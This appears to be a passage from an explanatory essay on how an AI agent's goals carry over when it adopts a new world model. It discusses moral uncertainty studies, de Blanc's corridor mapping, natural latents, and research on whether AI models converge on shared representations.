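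Podgorski's objection seems right about people as they are. It doesn't rule out an answer that they would reach after *ideal* reflection, since such reflection might correct their intuitions as well as their reasoning. So the test needs another step if the program still has doubts once it knows the facts about the world. Its designers could make copies of it and let each copy reflect in a way that the original would accept, each considering the arguments in a different order. If all the copies conclude that carbon-14 counts, the original probably had an answer that it hadn't worked out. If half decide that it counts and half that it doesn't, and none has made a mistake by the original's standards, then the original's goal was indeterminate on that point, and each copy removed its doubt by making a decision.

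This would be strong evidence but not proof. The copies might agree only because they share a bias, and if they split evenly, an epistemicist could maintain that "diamond" has a sharp boundary that half of them missed. Also, nobody can perform this experiment on a person.

### How people describe their own doubts

Psychologists can at least ask people whether they would still be in doubt if they knew the facts. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) includes two studies, done with Markus Germar, on whether people distinguish factual from normative uncertainty when they judge moral questions. Normative uncertainty here means doubt about how to evaluate the facts, such as how much weight to give each of two conflicting values.

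In the first study, 265 people recruited through German universities each described a real situation in which they were unsure what would have been morally right. They then rated statements about their uncertainty on a seven-point scale. One statement was that there would be "significant doubts" about how to evaluate the situation morally even if the person knew everything about it. Others were that the person lacked information or couldn't foresee the consequences.

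Theisen and Germar used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found three reliable groups, which they called lack of information, unclear consequences and normative uncertainty. The statement about knowing everything belonged clearly to the third group. Its loading, which measures how closely a statement follows a group, was 0.67 there and close to zero on the two factual groups. People's answers therefore followed the distinction philosophers draw, although nobody had explained it to them.

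The second study tested whether the two kinds of doubt respond to different causes. Each of 402 participants judged eight scenarios, four about an oil ship in distress and four about a company facing public criticism. The simplest company scenario involved a choice between two climate policies, one known to be 45% effective and the other 15%. A second made the facts uncertain by comparing a policy known to be 15% effective with one that might be 40% effective. A third created a conflict of values by setting a climate policy against a workplace safety policy, with the effects of both known. The fourth combined the uncertain facts with the conflict of values.

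The table shows how each change affected participants' scores, which came from ratings on a six-point scale. The adjusted figures compare answers at the same level of overall moral certainty.

| Score | Effect of uncertain facts | Effect of conflicting values |
|---|---|---|
| Factual uncertainty | +1.32 | +0.84 |
| Normative uncertainty | +1.35 | +1.57 |
| Factual uncertainty, adjusted | +0.33 | −0.07 |
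| Normative uncertainty, adjusted | +0.24 | +0.56 |

Before the adjustment, each change raised both scores, and uncertain facts raised them about equally. Afterwards, the conflict of values had no clear effect on factual uncertainty and the largest effect on normative uncertainty. This supports the distinction, but the adjustment should be treated with some caution because the changes to the scenarios also affected how certain people felt overall. The two kinds of uncertainty were also closely correlated, at 0.78 before the adjustment and 0.49 after it. Theisen and Germar suggest that they overlap partly because someone who doesn't know the facts also faces the moral question of how to act without knowing them.

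The effects of the two sources of doubt also did not simply add up. Uncertain facts and conflicting values together raised the unadjusted factual score by about 0.85, less than uncertain facts did alone.

These studies measured what people said about their doubts, not how they acted on them, so they don't solve the problem of the two sisters. Also, most of the normative statements were about conflicting values, and a conflict like Dana's doesn't have to involve uncertainty. But the results make it hard to claim that all moral doubt feels like missing information.

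In separate studies, Theisen asked people what their normative doubts were about. With the improved version of the question, participants chose their own values or their culture's in more than two thirds of cases, and they mostly wanted to resolve the doubt by learning about themselves. Many people therefore seem to regard doubt about what is right as factual doubt about people's values.

### When facts are evidence about value

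The two kinds of doubt can overlap without any confusion. In Podgorski's main example, an angel brings Heloise a present in a box. The angel knows exactly what is good, never lies, and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens the box. Heloise can tell from a squeal that the box contains either an azzip or a buzzip. She gives even odds to two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed. A devil then brings a similar box and tells her, just as honestly, that opening it will cause something very bad.

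Heloise should obviously open the angel's box and leave the devil's closed. But in both cases she gives even odds to the two creatures, and she also gives even odds to the two theories. If she calculates the expected value of opening each box on each theory, she gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 every time. Averaging across the theories also gives −0.5, so she would leave the angel's box closed too.

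The calculation goes wrong because it treats Heloise's two doubts as independent. If Theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. Podgorski proposes using the probabilities that she would assign to the creatures if each theory were true. Opening the angel's box is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and opening the devil's is worth −2.

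Podgorski uses the example against philosophers who think that only factual uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. Heloise's probabilities for the creatures are the same in both cases, so a theory based only on those probabilities must imply the same advice about both boxes. These philosophers could instead use the probabilities she would have if she accepted the true theory of value, whatever she actually believes.

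Podgorski tests this reply with a story about Huck, who is very confident that property rights are inviolable, and Tom, who believes that only pleasure and suffering matter. In the story, Tom is right. Tom wants them to steal a neighbor's book that they both think contains all the moral truths. He will be pleased if the book agrees with him and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. If Tom's theory is true, the book almost certainly agrees with him, so the reply implies that Huck should help steal it. Yet Huck thinks that stealing it would be wrong and would probably cause a rampage. Podgorski doubts that any sensible motive could lead Huck to help.

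Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021), argues that the existing arguments of this kind fail, and that the philosophers they target can escape even stronger ones. That dispute is about which doubts should guide a choice, and the doubts are connected whichever side is right. For example, if Heloise looked inside the angel's box and saw an azzip, she would know that Theory A was true.

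The same thing happens without angels. Podgorski describes a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she judges worthiest. If you became convinced that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, you would expect to find her at the homeless shelter. The inference also works in reverse. Suppose you think the worthiest cause is either poverty relief or communist revolution, with equal probability, and that Ulrikke has an 80% chance of choosing correctly between them. If you see her at the shelter, you should become 80% confident that poverty relief is the worthiest cause.

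The diamond-making program could learn about its goal in the same way if it found an old receipt showing that its programmers had once returned a batch of carbon-14 diamond. The doubt that would remain once all the facts were in therefore depends on which facts are included. The receipt and Ulrikke's Saturdays may settle a good deal about value, so the same agent with the same goal will have more doubt left if the facts cover only the physics of carbon and the effects of charity.

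## How well goals carry over from one world model to another

The diamond-making program needed its programmers' old receipt only because carbon-14 is a borderline case. Ordinary diamond has an obvious counterpart in nuclear physics, so a goal that mentioned only carbon-12 would carry over without ambiguity. Treating the uncertainty as empirical is safest in cases like this, so it matters how often the things goals mention have clear counterparts in a better model.

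### A corridor with an extra place

In the paper that named ontological crises, de Blanc also proposed a procedure for finding the counterparts. His models have a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. After each action, the agent senses something that depends on the new state, with probabilities given by a matrix A.

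The agent has a utility function *U* over the states of its old model but now believes a new model. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)). The map can be probabilistic. If it maps a new state to several old ones, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by the map's probabilities.

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, however anyone has labeled their states, and if the structures are nearly the same, it should come close to pairing the states one to one. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones and measures how well each model can imitate the other. Starting from a new state, one can translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The result should be close to what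 the new model predicts directly. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ ψT₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The terms for A follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which gives matrices of the wrong sizes to multiply.)

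De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places, then learns that there are five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search that started at random and kept making small improvements got stuck at several different maps. The table shows the best map from ten runs and the utilities it gives for two possible goals.

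| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third (the middle) | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc gave the agent the goal of standing at the right end, which carries over cleanly. The agent can see when it is at the right end in either model, which is a strong reason for the procedure to match the two right ends. De Blanc thought one could just about argue for the fourth place instead, because the old right end was also three steps from the left end.

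The models match each other poorly at the places in between, which the agent's senses don't distinguish. For example, an agent that steps right from the new second place always arrives at the new third place. But φ translates the new second place into the old second place, and from there the old model predicts a move to the old third place. ψ then translates the old third place into the new fourth place with probability 0.715 and the new third place with probability only 0.283.

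### What the 0.503 means

If the goal had been to reach the second location, the middle of the new corridor would have a utility of 0.503. This number could be the chance that the middle is the location the agent wanted, or the degree to which standing there achieves the goal. It could also be a sign that the goal doesn't determine whether the middle counts as that location.

These readings lead to different behavior. Suppose the agent can either stand in the middle or toss a coin that sends it to the new second place, worth 1, or to the right end, worth 0. If 0.503 is a chance, the middle is slightly better than the coin toss, but the agent would do much better to find out first whether the middle counts. It could then stand there if the middle counts and toss the coin otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.503 × 1 + 0.497 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75. So it should be willing to give up almost 0.25 in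 expected utility to find out. If 0.503 is a degree of success, the agent has nothing to find out and should go straight to the middle. If the goal is indeterminate, the middle is best on one refinement and the coin toss is best on another, so Williams's rule, Caprice, permits either.

The chance reading is hard to defend here because the agent already knows the whole layout of the corridor. The old second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second place is still one step from the left end, but the middle place is now two steps from the right end. Walking the corridor won't show the agent which description was the real one.

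The goal played no part in calculating the number, because the weights come from how well the models predict each other. This counts against reading the number as a degree of success, though that reading is more natural. An agent that had wanted to be two steps from an exit at the right end should give the middle a utility of 1 and the new second place a utility of 0, but φ ranks the second place higher. Each corridor is also the same in mirror image, so neither favors 0.503 over 0.496, and the difference probably comes from the search. Unless the agent had some further reason for wanting the second place, the number is best read as a sign of indeterminacy.

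### A staircase or a slope

In a commentary on de Blanc's paper, Thomas Colthurst objects that *U*(φ(*s*)) may not be what the agent wants even if φ is correct. He imagines an agent that wants to get as far as it can along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and whose utility is the number of its position. The agent then discovers that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten of them in each old position. Positions 90 to 99 all translate into the old position 9, so they all have a utility of 9, and an agent at 90 has no reason to go on to 99.

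Colthurst thinks the agent would want a smooth slope rather than this staircase, with a utility of about *x*/10 at position *x*. He suggests that it start with a preference for some utility functions over others, such as smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. It would then adopt the function it most prefers among those that give each group of ten new positions the same average as the old position they came from. (Strictly, that makes the slope *x*/10 − 0.45, but subtracting a constant doesn't affect any choice.)

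A probabilistic φ could smooth out the steps, for example by dividing position 15 equally between the old positions 1 and 2. But de Blanc's procedure chooses φ for how well it predicts, so it would smooth them only if the smoother φ happened to predict well.

The staircase and the slope are both consistent with everything in the agent's old goal, but walking from 90 to 99 is worth nothing on the staircase and 0.9 on the slope. Colthurst calls the preferences that would decide between them meta-preferences and thinks the designer should supply them. He also gives the example of a robot that is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another. Its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be equally cautious about the new resource, and he says there is no predetermined right answer.

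Colthurst is more optimistic about φ itself. He thinks a robot would seldom have to construct it, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This supports the empirical reading considerably, although relativity also supplied two translations of Newton's "mass".

De Blanc ends by suggesting a different approach, in which the designer uses a single model, specifies utilities for only some of its states and lets the agent generalize to the rest. For the corridor, the model could have nine states, four for the short version and five for the long one, with utilities specified only for the short version's four. Doubt about which version of the corridor is real would then be the same kind as doubt about where the agent is in it, since both are about which of the nine states the agent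 is in.

This is tidier, but the doubt about the goal remains. An agent that knows it is in the middle of the long corridor knows which state is actual, but it still needs a rule for giving that state a utility. The rule also has to set a scale. With φ, every new utility is an average of old ones, so the two models share a unit, but nothing in the new model can be better than the best thing in the old one. A rule without that restriction could make the right end of the long corridor worth 2 instead of 1, and the agent would then care more about what it did if the corridor was long.

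### Variables that any good model can express

De Blanc mentions another agent, which knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, de Blanc thinks it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate anything.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which such a goal must have a counterpart. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. She can have one if Λ meets two conditions:

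Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one part from the other. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately one. You can work out the temperature from any sizable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn practically nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in another some distance away.

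The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, so that it accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Both parts contain the value of Alice's variable, so they share that information. Everything they share goes through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's, though it may also contain a lot more information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of X₁ as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂, so her variable must meet the redundancy condition.

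Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Given one batch, her uncertainty about the majority in the other averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can work out Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

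So the agent that wants a certain temperature can carry its goal over to the quantum model with little difficulty. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about different portions of the gas and explains why they are connected, some function *f* of its variables gives the old temperature. The agent can then value a quantum state at *U*(*f*(state)), without fractional weights or a change of scale. Its remaining doubts are about physics.

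### When the guarantee gives out

The theorem applies only where the two models agree, and agents usually change models because the new one predicts something different. If the agents' predictions differ even slightly, the guarantee can fail. The theorem also doesn't determine what happens outside the range where the models agree, since several functions of the new variables may match the old variable within that range but differ beyond it. Finally, it implies that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

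Many parts of the world have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts share a feature that can be determined exactly from any one of them and that explains the whole connection between them. Psychologists often explain people's scores on several tests by hidden factors, but a factor can rarely be determined exactly from one test score. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, argues that the factors remain partly indeterminate even when researchers know how many there are and have removed the other familiar ambiguities. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee would therefore not cover a goal to reduce depression, if depression is such a factor.

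A weaker version of redundancy covers more cases. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and a bather gets goose pimples at about the same low temperatures. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, but once you have seen one, you learn almost nothing more about it from the other. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that in such cases there is always another variable that approximately meets the strict condition. In this example, that variable would be whether the room is cold enough for fog and goose pimples. The proof contained a mistake, but a new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026.

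Under the new proof, the errors could grow by a factor of up to 1,771, so a total error of 0.001 bits could become nearly 1.8 bits, more than the uncertainty in a coin toss. Later versions reduced the factor to 96. Even with a perfect bound, only whether the room is cold carries over in this example, and someone who wanted the room to be exactly 18 degrees would need better evidence than fog and goose pimples.

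A more serious difficulty is that the theorem can translate a goal into one the agent would reject. Suppose a woman believes that her ancestors' ghosts control the harvests in two villages, and that either harvest reveals whether the ghosts are happy. In her model, their happiness is a natural latent. A meteorologist makes the same predictions but explains both harvests by rainfall. By the theorem, the ghosts' happiness is a function of rainfall, so her goal of making the ghosts happy becomes a goal of having plenty of rain. She might well want rain too, but few people would say she had been holding her ceremonies to get it. The theorem matches variables by the information they carry, which is often not what people care about.

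### Whether AI models form matching concepts

The theorem establishes when concepts must match, but they may match far more often in practice. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and conclude that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying what a word could refer to before they hear it. If so, people share a short list of candidate meanings, which would make it much easier to tell what a sample is an example of.

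AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can inspect their internal representations, the lists of numbers they convert each picture or sentence into. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model's representations. The more capable the language model, the more its neighbors overlapped with the vision model's.

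Most of the recent tests support a narrower claim about convergence, though some researchers regard the question as more or less settled. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends this judgment to the human brain.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Larger models tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists resemble each other more by chance. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the scores and counted only the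 similarity above this baseline.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they used one standard measure that compares the whole layout of the representations, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity by the overlap between nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

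In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that different models even agree closely on which items are nearest neighbors. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbor because the collection contains no closer match. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew, so the models still agreed on broad categories.

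Longer captions narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. But models that worked with the same kind of data agreed closely. Even within a single category of pictures, six language models that read descriptions of the pictures agreed about which were more alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is perhaps the best evidence for shared concepts, although the models had presumably learned from much the same human writing.

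Models can also resemble each other before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random settings, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The trained models were most alike in how they represented their inputs and less alike in the reasoning that followed.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, rather than between near neighbors and the whole layout. They connected all the items in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. The trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length, and it nearly disappeared under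 the strictest requirement.

Shi, Han and colleagues compared these studies in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) and concluded that they conflict largely because they use different standards of agreement. About 88% of the links shared by the networks in You and colleagues' study join an item to its nearest neighbor, so that result mostly repeats the earlier one. The falling overlap in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections is at least partly due to a finer test of agreement. The correction for chance can also distort a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether whole layouts converge.

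The tests suggest that models agree on broad categories, and that models of the same kind agree on much finer detail. They don't yet show that an image model and a text model converge on the same detailed description of the world.

### Which goals a match would help

If two models share a concept, a goal built from that concept carries over from one to the other, and the agent only has to find out which model is true. Somebody who wants more cars and fewer bicycles could probably use either a vision model or a language model to recognize success. But the hard cases for a goal tend to be at the edges of its categories, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for the goal of making diamond, and different kinds of model agree least on fine distinctions.

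Agreement between two models about which things are closest to each other is also not enough to settle choices that involve risk. Suppose a collector wants a copy as close as possible to a lost painting, and her utility is minus the distance between the copy and the original. Two models rank copies A, B and C in the same order.

| Distance from the original | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
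| Model 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

She can have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. The gamble has an expected utility of −3.5 in both models. B is worth −2 in Model 1, so she should take it, and −5 in Model 2, so she should gamble. The copies have the same order of similarity to the original in both models, but if her goal was simply to have the closest copy, that goal doesn't determine which set of distances to use.

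A match between models also doesn't show that the concept fits the world. Two models that had learned only from chemistry books of the 1770s would probably have very similar concepts of phlogiston. A goal of collecting phlogiston would carry over from one to the other, but not to modern chemistry. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, people risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a real representation.

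Some goals also depend on more than the concepts used to state them. Even if two models included the same facts about everything chimpanzees can do, that wouldn't settle how much to care about chimpanzees.
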